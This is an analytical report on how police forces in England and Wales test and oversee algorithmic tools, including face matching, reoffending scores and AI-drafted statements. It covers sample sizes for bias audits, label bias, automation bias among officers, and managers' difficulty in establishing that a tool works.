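An overall false positive rate of 7% could be 7% for everyone, or 6% for most people and 14% for a minority. To find out, the tester has to calculate the rate separately for each group, by taking the people who did not offend and working out what share of them the tool flagged. The College calls this a bias audit and says a force's own analysts can do it, but it gives no minimum number of cases.

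Suppose the true rates are 14% in one group and 7% in another. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which gives at most a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is 7.85 × (0.1204 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.0049, or about 300 people in each group who did not offend.

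An offender manager's own casework is far too small to show whether a tool wrongly flags one group more often than another. Suppose the tool's error rate is twice as high for one group, and she knows the outcomes for 20 people in each group who did not offend. She would expect about three false flags in the group with the higher rate and one or two in the other. But about one time in three, the group with the higher rate would have no more false flags than the other, by chance. She also deals mostly with people the tool has flagged, so, like South Wales Police in *Bridges*, she cannot count the people it did not flag.

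Missed cases are harder to compare because there are fewer of them. To distinguish a sensitivity of 75% from one of 65%, a force needs about 325 high-harm people in each group. With a base rate of 5.4%, that means records of about 6,000 people per group, and more to examine combinations such as young Black women. DARAT's developers planned to examine such combinations because a model can become fairer to broad groups while becoming less fair to the smaller groups within them. They kept personal characteristics out of the model but needed them for the test, so a force that doesn't record ethnicity reliably cannot do this step. The performance figures that West Midlands Police published in 2022 have no breakdown by ethnicity, sex or age.

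### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these calculations treat the police record as the truth. But nobody records every offence, so testers use arrests, charges or convictions as stand-ins. The West Midlands model used charges and similar outcomes such as cautions. In 2022 only 7.49% of the force's residential burglary cases and 8.96% of its robberies ended that way. If the model flagged a prolific burglar whom nobody had charged, the test would count that as a false positive. On the other hand, West Midlands Police's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024) explains that an "offender" in police data is someone the force has charged, and that the data does not record whether a court convicted them.

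This matters most when the police are more likely to catch one group than another. If two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 who reoffend, a perfect tool would flag exactly those 200 people in each group. But if the police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, the tool's false positive rate, measured against arrests, would be 11% in the first group and 16% in the second. It would look biased against the group that the police catch less often. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would flag twice as many people in the first group and appear to make no mistakes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) identifies this as a critical problem for tests of racial bias that rely on rearrest.

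Giving a model more data can make it worse at predicting behaviour. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares a simple model with one that also uses a person's neighbourhood. Knowing that someone lives in a heavily policed area helps to predict arrest, but wrongly raises the estimate of how likely they are to offend. Under some conditions the complex model predicted arrests better but behaviour worse, so a tester with only arrest data would have picked the wrong model.

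One partial remedy is to count only serious violence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that the racial gap in arrests is a particular concern for crimes that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offences, and that researchers have often regarded arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure. But these arrests are much rarer, which makes the sample sizes above harder to reach. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this as a choice between plentiful data and meaningful data. The College admits that police data can be unrepresentative. When it consulted on its standards, StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, objected that an evaluation and a transparency report would not remedy this.

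The police also change the outcome when they act on a prediction. If an offender manager finds a flagged man a job and he stops offending, the record shows a false positive. If a court jails him, he may appear to have been low risk. DARAT's developers planned to use prison data to remove cases where the person was jailed, but cases where police help worked are harder to deal with. A force could leave some flagged people alone to see what happens, but few people would accept that if the prediction was of serious domestic violence. The developers called this "ethically more complicated" and said they would need a solution before going live.

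Extra police attention can make a tool's predictions look accurate. Sayer and colleagues cite a study of Chicago's list of people thought likely to be involved in gun violence. The study found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list was meant to help prevent violence, but it may have led mainly to surveillance. A tester who checked only whether the predictions came true could have mistaken these arrests for evidence that the list worked.

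### Trying it out with users

The College distinguishes alpha testing, which uses historical data, from beta testing, in which a small group of users try the tool in real conditions. It says outputs must not affect the public during a beta test.

Two West Midlands offender management units began using the dashboard in October 2021. Fifteen people had access, and about seven used it in a typical month in mid-2022. The force's own evaluator managed to interview five of them, none of them constables, and found them broadly positive. Alexander Babuta, an outside researcher, found that inspectors liked the system, but no constable or sergeant he heard from found it useful. They complained that it rated too many people as high harm, which fits the fall in precision, and that it missed others they knew to be dangerous. Few understood the difference between the harm score and the prediction. Babuta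 recommended a controlled evaluation of the predictive model before any operational use.

The units kept to their normal procedures during the test, but inspectors also passed some of the model's predictions to neighbourhood teams as suggestions for preventive work. This was probably well meant, and it predated the College's current standards, but it meant an unproven model could influence whom the police approached. A cleaner test would have officers record their own judgement first, then show them the prediction and log whether they changed their minds. This requires interviewers from outside the development team, protected time for constables and at least several months.

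### Watching it after launch

A tool can get worse even if nobody changes it. In January 2022, the number of West Midlands offenders classed as high harm suddenly jumped, which a one-off test in 2021 could not have caught. The force was not sure why, but suspected changes to the computer system that supplied the data.

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) advises forces to appoint a product manager, set limits that trigger retesting, and watch for supplier upgrades that change how a tool performs. Some warning signs, such as a jump in the number of flags, appear within days. Precision takes longer to measure because the outcomes have to happen first. DARAT's developers planned to check a dashboard weekly at first, but would learn whether a prediction was right only after six or twelve months. A force using two-year predictions could rely on a broken model for most of that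 time.

West Midlands Police did at least measure and publish the decline. The model was out of use by July 2023 while the ethics committee waited for more information, and the force left it out of the new dashboard it planned in 2024.

### What changes with language models

A reoffending prediction eventually turns out right or wrong, but a draft witness statement has no single correct version, because two competent officers could write different, acceptable statements from the same interview. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) identified 15 police tasks that language models might do, from translating interviews to summarising video, and 17 risks. They were most concerned about errors that alter the course of a case. An invented detail might make a weak case look strong enough to charge, or let the defence discredit an honest witness.

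In November 2025 the PROBabLE Futures project, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office brought together police, academics and industry for a day and a half to work out how to test such tools. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. Participants tried out four systems, but the findings are informed opinions rather than measurements of how well any tool performed.

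Standard scores can understate serious errors. Word error rate, for example, adds up the words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, and divides by the number of words in a correct transcript. In a 2,000-word interview, leaving out 40 "ums" gives an error rate of 2%, while leaving out the "not" in "I did not hit him" gives 0.05%. BLEU and ROUGE scores measure how far a translation or summary overlaps with a reference text, so a summary that swaps the attacker and the victim may still score well because it uses almost the same words.

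Ogbonna and colleagues recommend weighting errors by the harm they could do, so someone with legal knowledge must read them. They suggest involving prosecutors and defence lawyers as well as police officers. The test material should include strong accents, shouting, background noise and people talking over each other, preferably from real police recordings. Forces should start with simple cases such as shoplifting and move on to sexual offences only later.

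They also want forces to use human performance as the benchmark, as does the College. Its guidance suggests giving the same transcripts to the tool and to an officer who routinely writes statements, then asking an expert which version they prefer without revealing which is the tool's. The tester should repeat this with many transcripts and run the tool several times on each to see whether its output varies. The expert also needs the original recording, because otherwise they may prefer the version that reads better even if the tool made part of it up.

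Calder and colleagues point out that an evaluation of a witness statement tool at Hertfordshire Constabulary compared the tool's statements with officers' statements from different interviews. Any difference could therefore have come from the witnesses rather than from the officers or the tool. Fixing this means paying officers to write statements that the force may never use and paying experts to read both versions, even though the force probably bought the tool to save time.

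## Can the frontline officer tell when an output is wrong?

An officer on shift cannot run any of these tests. She can only compare an output with what she remembers and whatever else is in front of her, so the mistakes she can catch depend on the tool.

### What the officer has to go on

An officer checking a face match has two pictures to compare, as the operators in South Wales did. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, studied operators doing the same job in a control van during the last six deployments of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials, between June 2018 and February 2019. Some errors were obvious from the pictures. The software matched two people in Soho to somebody of the wrong sex, and one person in Romford to somebody of a different ethnicity. Also in Romford, officers stopped someone the software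 had correctly recognised but who was no longer wanted. The operators could not have caught this error by comparing the pictures, because it came from an out-of-date watchlist.

A risk score gives the officer less to compare. In Spain, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will be attacked again. According to the Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*, officers enter the information they have and the system assigns a risk level, which is linked to particular protection measures. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* describes the measures under the first version: at the lowest levels, officers discreetly checked on the woman from time to time, and at the highest, they gave her an alarm button, tracked the aggressor's movements or guarded her house.

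An officer who has just interviewed the woman can tell if an answer on the form is wrong, but not whether the formula gives that answer the right weight. AlgorithmWatch asked for the exact formula and did not get it. The offender manager in West Yorkshire is less able to spot errors, because other people probably entered most of the data behind the "high" rating.

Software that drafts police reports gets its facts in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes products in which the officer types in the facts or answers the software's questions aloud. Because she supplied the facts, an invented detail should look unfamiliar to her. If the software works from a recording instead, she has to rely on her memory or play the recording again to check the report. She will probably find an omission harder to notice than an odd detail.

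Errors are even harder for an officer to spot if she wasn't present at the events the output describes. Statewatch reports that the government wants every force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027. An officer who receives a two-page summary of 3,000 phone messages can look up the messages it mentions. But to find out whether it left out an important one, she would have to read the rest, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

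Relying on officers to catch errors also assumes that they want the output to be right. Statewatch describes an officer in Derbyshire accused of using generative AI to create evidential material in several cases. If the allegation is true, the officer who was supposed to check the output was misusing the tool.

### How officers judged face matches in London

Fussey and Murray analysed 42 matches from the London trials. Officers rejected 16 matches and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22 and found that the software had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

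Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites this as a case of police judging matches to be correct at three times the true rate. That ratio compares the 26 matches officers accepted with the eight that were correct, so it counts the four people who got away as false matches. If all four had been correctly matched, the ratio would be nearer two, but the officers would still have trusted the software too much.

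But the officers did catch some errors, at most 16 of the 30, or about half. That figure assumes that all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, but nobody checked the identity of the people they let go. Twice, careful checking nearly led them to miss a correct match. In Soho, one officer left the van to make a stop while colleagues were deciding that the age difference ruled out the match. In Romford, the officers in the van rejected a match, but a team on the street stopped the person anyway. Both people were arrested.

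The officers seem to have improved with practice. At the first two deployments, in Stratford, they accepted all five matches, all of which were wrong. Nobody rejected a match until midway through the third deployment. Over the last four, they rejected 16 of 37, and eight of the 17 people they checked had been matched correctly. Watchlists and procedures also changed, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. But an officer who stops someone after a face match usually learns within minutes whether it was right, while an offender manager may wait two years to find out whether a prediction was right, or may never be told.

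The operators also had very little time. If the officers making the stops stood near the cameras, the operators had only moments to decide, but officers who stood further away were more likely to lose the person. On 17 December 2018 the radio and tablets failed, so an operator left the van to pursue someone on foot. The match was wrong, and a later review found important differences between the two pictures. In Romford, the officers' policy was to make the stop when those in the van disagreed.

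These results are more than seven years old, so they are weak evidence of how accurate current software is. Better software may make the operator's job harder, because if it stops matching men with women, the remaining false matches will mostly be of people who look alike, such as Shaun Thompson and his brother.

### Deference and selective trust

The London officers' early acceptance of every match looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Green divides this bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The London figures cover only errors of commission, since an operator has no reason to check a passer-by whom the software ignored.

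Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them assume that people can judge whether an algorithm's output is right. Green concluded that most research contradicts this, because people judge outputs badly and so reject good advice and follow bad advice. However, much of this research comes from outside policing. Green's evidence on police officers comes mainly from the London trials and a wrongful arrest in Detroit.

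A Dutch experiment suggests that police officers are more selective. For *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen sent an online survey to about 400 street-level officers in May 2021, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. Each officer read up to three scenarios, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and in each chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places.

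The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place police would normally favour. These officers said that cash machine robbers almost always escape by motorway in fast cars, so police would expect to go to the place near the motorway. The researchers then varied at random whether the AI recommended that place and whether it gave a short explanation.

Officers trusted the advice more when it matched what police would normally do. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust was 5.25 for expected advice and 4.87 for unexpected advice. Those who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. The explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues concluded that officers do not follow AI blindly and can, to some extent, correct a faulty system.

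The experiment does not really show the last part. None of the scenarios had a right answer, so it measured whether officers agreed with the advice, not whether they could recognise bad advice. Even the unexpected advice scored well above the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also excluded a group that received no advice from their analysis, so the results do not show how much the advice changed officers' choices.

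It does suggest that an officer is more likely to question an output that surprises her. This helps if the tool makes errors that she would not make, but a tool trained on police records may make the same mistakes she does. If officers have long overestimated the risk from young men on one estate, a model trained on their intelligence reports may do the same, and the offender manager will find its "high" ratings convincing. As Selten and colleagues point out, she may then distrust a corrected model because its ratings differ from her own judgement.

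Other frontline workers often pay little attention to their tools. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed public-sector staff and found that most combined the tool's output with their own judgement, some ignored it and few deferred to it. But people who defer may not realise it, or may not want to tell an interviewer. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, published in 2026, avoids this problem by using transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to fit it.

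If offender managers also ignore the scores, a "medium" will have little effect, whether it is right or wrong. Ignoring a score because it lacks context does not check whether it is correct, since the same complaint applies to accurate scores.

### When officers change the result

Spanish officers can change VioGén's risk level, but ABC News reports that they accept it 95% of the time, a figure that probably describes the first version of the system. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether officers are rubber-stamping the levels, as people often claim, or the levels are usually right. Suppose officers make 1,000 assessments and change 50. If the system was wrong in exactly those 50 cases, the officers caught every error. If it was wrong in 200, they missed at least 150.

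ABC News also reports that 274 women whose cases were in the system have been killed, dozens of them after being rated at low or no risk. Even a sound system will give a low rating to some women who are later killed, so these deaths do not prove that an officer should have changed the rating.

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). The new version, VioGén 2, has additional risk indicators and recalibrated algorithms, which the head of the responsible unit said reduce the risk of error (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, 2025). It also requires more detailed information from the police and no longer rates anyone as "no risk" (StopVAW, *Spain*, 2025).

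Officers can improve on a tool's output when they have information it lacks. The West Midlands offender managers, for example, recognised the names of people in prison. Green cites another example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff had overridden many of a screening tool's errors.

But people also override good advice. Green describes evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which led to more people being detained. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

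One possible reason for the difference is that some overrides rest on a new fact and others on a different impression of the same facts. An officer who knows that a man is in prison can improve on a prediction that he will commit a burglary next week. There is less reason to expect her to do better than the score when she only has a bad feeling about someone.

### The 2026 interviews

Most recent evidence from England and Wales consists of people's accounts of what happens. For *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), the PROBabLE Futures team interviewed police officers, government officials, lawyers, oversight bodies, academics and technology vendors between May 2025 and January 2026. From these interviews, the team found that human review often exists in name only, which Northumbria University says gives a false sense of assurance. The team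 did not measure how many errors reviewers missed, so "often" is its own judgement. Still, the interviews describe current British practice more directly than experiments on Dutch officers or American judges do.

They also warn that people may stop checking a tool as it approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a tool makes serious errors in 50 of every 1,000 draft statements and the officers reviewing them catch 40, so ten get through. The supplier then improves the tool so that it makes only ten errors per 1,000. If the officers, having seen hundreds of good drafts in a row, stop reading carefully and catch none, ten errors still get through. The statements are no more reliable than before, even though the tool is five times better. The officers have saved some time, but the force can no longer claim that their review is a safeguard.

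Errors are harder to spot when one tool feeds another. If transcription software drops the "not" from "I did not hit him", a second tool may accurately summarise the wrong transcript. An officer who compares the summary with the transcript will find that they agree, and would have to go back to the recording to find the mistake.

The same researchers also found benefits in transcription and redaction where forces had designed and evaluated the tools carefully, so officers need not distrust every output. The University of Queensland's *Will AI tools make better police officers* (2026), which draws on unpublished research, suggests that officers need to both trust and mistrust AI recommendations. That may well be right, but it does not help an officer with 12 drafts to approve work out which one to mistrust.

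### Training, warnings and written reasons

Training is the most popular remedy. The Queensland researchers recommend training officers to recognise bias, and the College of Policing offers e-learning on AI and says users should understand a tool's risks and limitations. Green accepts that training reduces some aspects of automation bias, but in the research Green reviewed, the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

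Briefings can also undo officers' training. In the London trials, officers consistently heard at briefings that an alert alone was not enough to confirm someone's identity. But at one briefing an officer also said that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Officers might have checked alerts more carefully if they had been told that most alerts so far had been wrong.

Explanations made no significant difference in the Dutch experiment, and Green cites studies in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. This is not very surprising, since an explanation such as "suspects of robberies often flee via the highway" sounds just as plausible when the suspects in question took another route.

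The College of Policing suggests adding a disclaimer to AI-generated answers saying that they may not be fully reliable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court similarly required a list of known concerns to accompany a risk score used in sentencing. Green objects that the court gave judges conflicting guidance by praising such scores as reliable while warning that they might be wrong. A disclaimer on every output also doesn't help the officer decide which ones to question.

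An error rate for outputs of a particular kind would be more useful. For each match in the last four London deployments, Fussey and Murray list the similarity score that the software gave the two pictures. The force used the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.55. Sorting the matches by score gives this result:

| Similarity score | Correct | Wrong | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd |
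| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.61 or more | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 4 |

An operator with this table would have had good reason to be more sceptical of the lower scores. The numbers are tiny, and 0.61 looks like a good dividing line partly because it fits these results, so the next deployment might have gone differently. But even this rough guide required results from four deployments, and no operator could have produced it from one afternoon's alerts. Somebody therefore has to do part of the tool validation before an error rate can be displayed.

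Some organisations require staff to give written reasons, or get a supervisor's approval, before they override an algorithm. These rules still needed testing when Green was writing in 2022. They also make agreeing with the tool less work than disagreeing. A busy officer who doubts a "high" rating can accept it with one click, but to override it she has to write a paragraph or find her sergeant. Requiring a short reason for both choices would remove this incentive to agree, though officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time.

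A more promising idea is to ask the officer for her own judgement before showing her the tool's. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithmic advice. Asking first would also give the force a record of when the tool changed an officer's mind. But the Dutch results suggest that once she has committed to an answer, she may trust the tool only if it agrees with her.

A second reviewer can help, depending on what happens when the two disagree. In Romford, street officers received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the operators in the van, partly because the force wanted an extra check. But the street officers never rejected a decision to stop someone, and they frequently overruled decisions not to.

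Suppose each of two officers accepts half of all wrong matches and 90% of correct ones, and they judge independently. If both must agree to a stop, they will act on 25% of the wrong matches and 81% of the correct ones. If either can order a stop, as happened in Romford, they will act on 75% of the wrong matches and 99% of the correct ones. Two officers looking at the same pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion will change these percentages less than the example suggests under either rule.

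In *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts*, the College of Policing also publicised an experiment on some of these questions. It is a ten-minute survey that, in July 2026, aimed for at least 120 responses, with about 24 people in each condition. A study with groups that small can reliably detect only large effects. For example, if half of one group spotted an error, about 85% of another would have to spot it for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

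None of the experiments described here tested officers on AI-drafted reports, although a force could do this fairly cheaply. It could take 50 drafts for which it has the recordings, plant one error in each of ten, and count how many its officers find in the time they normally have. Repeating the test with different training or warnings would show which ones helped.

### Data, skill, time and resources

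An officer has the most data to check an output against when she witnessed the event or has the recording, and the least when the output is a risk score, where she sees only one record. The College of Policing says officers need to know what data a tool's outputs come from and what correlations it makes, so that they can explain their decisions. A force may be unable to tell them this if it bought the tool from a secretive supplier.

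The officer already has many of the skills needed to check an output, such as noticing that a witness would never have used a certain phrase. She also needs to know how often the tool is wrong. She doesn't have to become a statistician to understand this, but a general course on AI cannot teach it to her.

Time may be the hardest problem in checking AI-drafted statements. Suppose an officer used to spend an hour writing up a 40-minute interview. Software now produces a draft in a minute, and she can read it in five. If she also listens to the whole recording, she saves about a quarter of an hour. If the force bought the software to save 55 minutes per statement, it has assumed she won't listen to the recording.

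An officer who finds a mistake also needs somebody to report it to. The College says that force policy should give users a way to raise concerns. Fifty similar reports from different officers might reveal a fault that none of them could have seen alone, but somebody at headquarters has to collect the reports and know how to analyse them.

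## Can local management establish that a tool works?

Unlike an officer on shift, managers hold the records of thousands of cases, can pay a laboratory to run tests, and can switch a tool off or refuse to buy it. Whether they can tell that it works depends on what they need to know for each decision and whether anyone can give them that information.

### What managers decide

David Tucker of the College of Policing told the House of Lords inquiry in November 2021 that the chief constable decides whether to buy a technology and in what circumstances the force will use it (Justice and Home Affairs Committee, *New technologies and the application of the law*, transcript, 2021). He said somebody then decides on each deployment, and an officer decides whether to act on the result. He did not include the decision to stop using the tool, which managers also have to make.

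| Decision | What a manager needs to know |
| --- | --- |
| Purchase | How the tool performs on this force's records, compared with what the force does now |
| Purpose | What will happen to the people it flags, and whether anyone has tested it for that use |
| Threshold | How many false flags and missed cases each setting produces, in each group |
| Training | Which errors users can catch, and which ones they are missing |
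| Withdrawal | Whether the tool has got worse, and what it costs to keep it working |

Nearly all of this depends on error rates. Paul Taylor, the chief scientific adviser to the police, told the same hearing that he wanted to go through false-alarm rates with chief constables so that they understood their options.

### What suppliers keep to themselves

A supplier's secrecy makes a tool's error rates harder to get, but not necessarily impossible. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford academic quoted in Computer Weekly's *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training*, told the Lords that people who won't explain an algorithm either don't want to or don't know how it works, and that neither was acceptable in criminal justice. An explanation would help a force find out why a tool does badly with one group, but a tester can measure how often it is wrong without seeing the code, by running it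 on cases with known answers. A manager negotiating a contract should therefore care most about the right to test the product, publish the results and be told about updates.

Someone still has to pay for the testing. Taylor told the Lords that if he held suppliers responsible, they would want to test so much that the product might no longer be worth developing. He did not want to "stifle the market", but he needed the tests.

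Believing the supplier is easier for managers than establishing for themselves that a tool works. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* describes criticism of the force's early equality assessment, which relied entirely on tests of other companies' algorithms. Critics also accused the force of repeating misleading claims from its supplier, Corsight, about the software's lack of bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes its tests of facial recognition, had nothing to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited. Essex could have found this out by asking, without seeing any trade secrets.

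A manager also has to keep track of which version the force is using. Biometric Update reports that the false match rate of Cognitec's software for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version. Police in New South Wales licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and dropped it in 2025 without ever updating it. An update would probably have reduced its errors, but the software would have needed testing again.

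Forces can't easily learn from each other's mistakes either. Zilka and colleagues found that forces could introduce a tool without a pilot and often did not publish the results of the pilots they ran. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police both tried the crime forecasting software PredPol and abandoned it, and another force considering it would want to know why.

### Outcomes that nobody records

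Even a cooperative supplier cannot provide data on outcomes that the force never recorded, or tell it what someone would have done if the police had not intervened. Software that forecasts where crime will happen is somewhat easier to test, because a force can ask its analysts to make their own forecast for the same streets. The test is still imperfect, because patrols can prevent the crimes they are sent to look for. Babuta and Oswald, in *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, cite British field trials in which the software was about twice as likely as analysts to predict the location of future crime. They thought the evidence was less clear for tools that score individuals, largely because little research existed on the algorithms in use.

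Other gaps exist because a force chooses not to collect the data. Essex Police explains in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that it does not normally collect demographic data on its watchlists, because it selects people using crime data and intelligence. That may be a good reason to leave ethnicity out of the selection. But if the cameras produce many alerts for Black men, a manager without demographic data cannot tell whether the software is better at recognising Black men or whether more of them are on the list.

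The prison manager mentioned earlier has similar difficulties. This manager must keep the categorisation tool's decisions free of bias and "implement change where necessary". A pilot suggested that the tool neither increased nor reduced the over-representation of ethnic minority prisoners in the higher-risk categories. As Zilka and colleagues note, this does not show that the tool was unbiased. For example, it could have reproduced any existing bias in prison intelligence about Muslim men.

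To find out, the manager would have to check whether the intelligence was true, which staff cannot easily do. One prison may also have too few new arrivals in each group for a reliable comparison. If the manager did find bias, it is hard to see how someone in one prison could correct an algorithm that the whole service uses. Unlike most police guidance, the instruction assigns the job to a particular person, but it does not give that person the means to do it.

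### People, training and money

Taylor told the Lords that scrutinising new technologies fully "requires a level of resource that we simply do not have". As a result, he said, chief constables and commissioners were "only partially informed".

He had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, so this is strong evidence, but he was describing a very demanding standard, which requires complete certainty about what a tool does in every situation. He also described less demanding checks. When a force introduced a tool, staff would compare its answers with those from the existing method for a time, and his office would later review samples of the results. He could call on more than 400 outside experts and a new science advisory council. A force could therefore do a useful check that was not exhaustive, provided that somebody organised it.

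Training was patchier. Tucker said there was "very little mandatory training in policing". The College trained people to use national systems, but forces bought most other technologies locally, so it could not provide national training for those. Taylor said that most products came with a training package from the supplier. Suppliers know their products best but have little incentive to teach customers how to find faults in them.

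When the committee pressed him on training, Tucker emphasised accountability, human rights and ethics, which he said were part of everything the College taught. A manager can learn from these principles that a tool should not treat people unfairly, but not how to work out from a table of results whether it does.

Lord Ricketts asked about OxRec, a tool for predicting violent reoffending that he understood the College was evaluating and that reportedly had a 40% false positive rate. Tucker did not know about that example but explained why such a rate would matter: "When you have everything looking like high risk, nothing is high risk." Neither he nor Taylor would name a maximum acceptable rate, which left each force to work out its own.

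Lord Blunkett asked how 43 chief constables could understand what was valid if nobody at the centre had the capacity to know. Darryl Preston, the commissioner for Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, admitted that the police had not always been "the most intelligent customer" and hoped that national procurement would help.

This evidence is five years old, and the College has since published the detailed standards described earlier, but forces still need staff who can meet them. In March 2026, audits of two forces by the data protection regulator, the ICO, still found room to improve training. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also says that all forces should routinely test facial recognition for bias.

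Employing data scientists does not by itself solve the training problem. West Midlands Police had its own data team, which built the harm score and measured its decline. Yet officers reported in an evaluation from West Midlands PCC (2023) that they had received too little training and written guidance before they had to use the score.

### Durham's reoffending tool

Durham Constabulary gave up its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) despite having developed it with researchers at the University of Cambridge. HART rated people in custody as low, moderate or high risk of offending over the next two years. Those rated moderate were eligible for Checkpoint, a four-month programme that let them avoid prosecution if they completed it.

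HART used random forests, a method that combines the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about them. According to Best Practice AI, the developers used 104,000 histories of people who had passed through Durham's custody suites over five years, with a two-year follow-up for each custody decision. Most of the predictors concerned a suspect's past offending, but they also included age, gender and area.

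A manager who heard only HART's 98% accuracy figure would have thought the tool much better than it was. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that in a trial that began in 2013, HART was right about 98% of low-risk suspects and 88% of high-risk ones. The force sensibly kept the predictions from influencing officers during the trial. But Best Practice AI gives an overall accuracy of only about 63%, from a validation study, and describes the 98% as HART's success at avoiding false negatives.

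Best Practice AI calls that study independent. Blue Line Jobs' *Police staff manager wins award for work on risk assessment tool* credits Durham's head of criminal justice with helping to validate HART, so the force was involved too. It is good for a senior manager to understand a tool that well, but validation by a force's own manager is not an outside check.

A later study compared HART with custody sergeants. It covered people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017 and followed them for two years. Tony Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported the preliminary results:

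| Measure | HART | Custody officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right overall | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Rated high risk, among people who returned to custody for a serious offence | 89.8% | 81.2% |
| Right when predicting low risk | 78.8% | 66.5% |

HART did clearly better on the second and third measures but barely better overall, so it must have done worse elsewhere. One likely reason is that its designers deliberately made it overestimate risk, according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*. That may have been sensible, since missing a violent offender could do much more harm than denying someone a place on Checkpoint.

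HART had three categories, so random guessing would be right only a third of the time. Fair Trials, which campaigns against predictive policing, was therefore unfair to call 53.8% no better than flipping a coin. The comparison with the sergeants is more damaging. By the formula used earlier for comparing groups, reliably detecting a real gap of 1.6 percentage points would take about 15,000 predictions from each side, or fewer if both rated the same people. Checkpoint may also have distorted the results by preventing some of the predicted offences.

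Durham used HART to assess about 12,200 people. Thompson reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020, though Fair Trials says the tool was in use until 2021. The force, quoted by Fair Trials, said it stopped because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" to meet ethical and legal standards of oversight.

The force's stated reason was the cost of upkeep, but it may not have been the only one. The follow-up period had ended by late 2019, so managers could have known by then that HART was little better than their sergeants, and a tool that added more would have been easier to pay for. Durham's partnership with Cambridge produced a serious evaluation, but the force still needed people and money to maintain the model after the research project finished.

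Other forces have used tools for longer with poorer results. In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) writes that Avon and Somerset Police and Bristol City Council shut down two risk-scoring models after years of use, when the scores turned out to be inaccurate and unfit for operational use.

### The Police National Database

National managers had much better evidence about the face-matching software in the Police National Database (PND), and they still chose a setting they knew was biased. Police use the software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office bought the algorithm, an older Cognitec product, and commissioned a test of it in winter 2023.

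The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers to search roughly 180,000 custody photographs, which were divided almost equally between Asian, Black and white people and between men and women. The volunteers came mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and some were police cadets. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match was therefore wrong.

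Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns candidates when the right person isn't in the database. The next table shows the results at different thresholds. The false positive columns give the share of searches for someone not in the database that returned at least one wrong person.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
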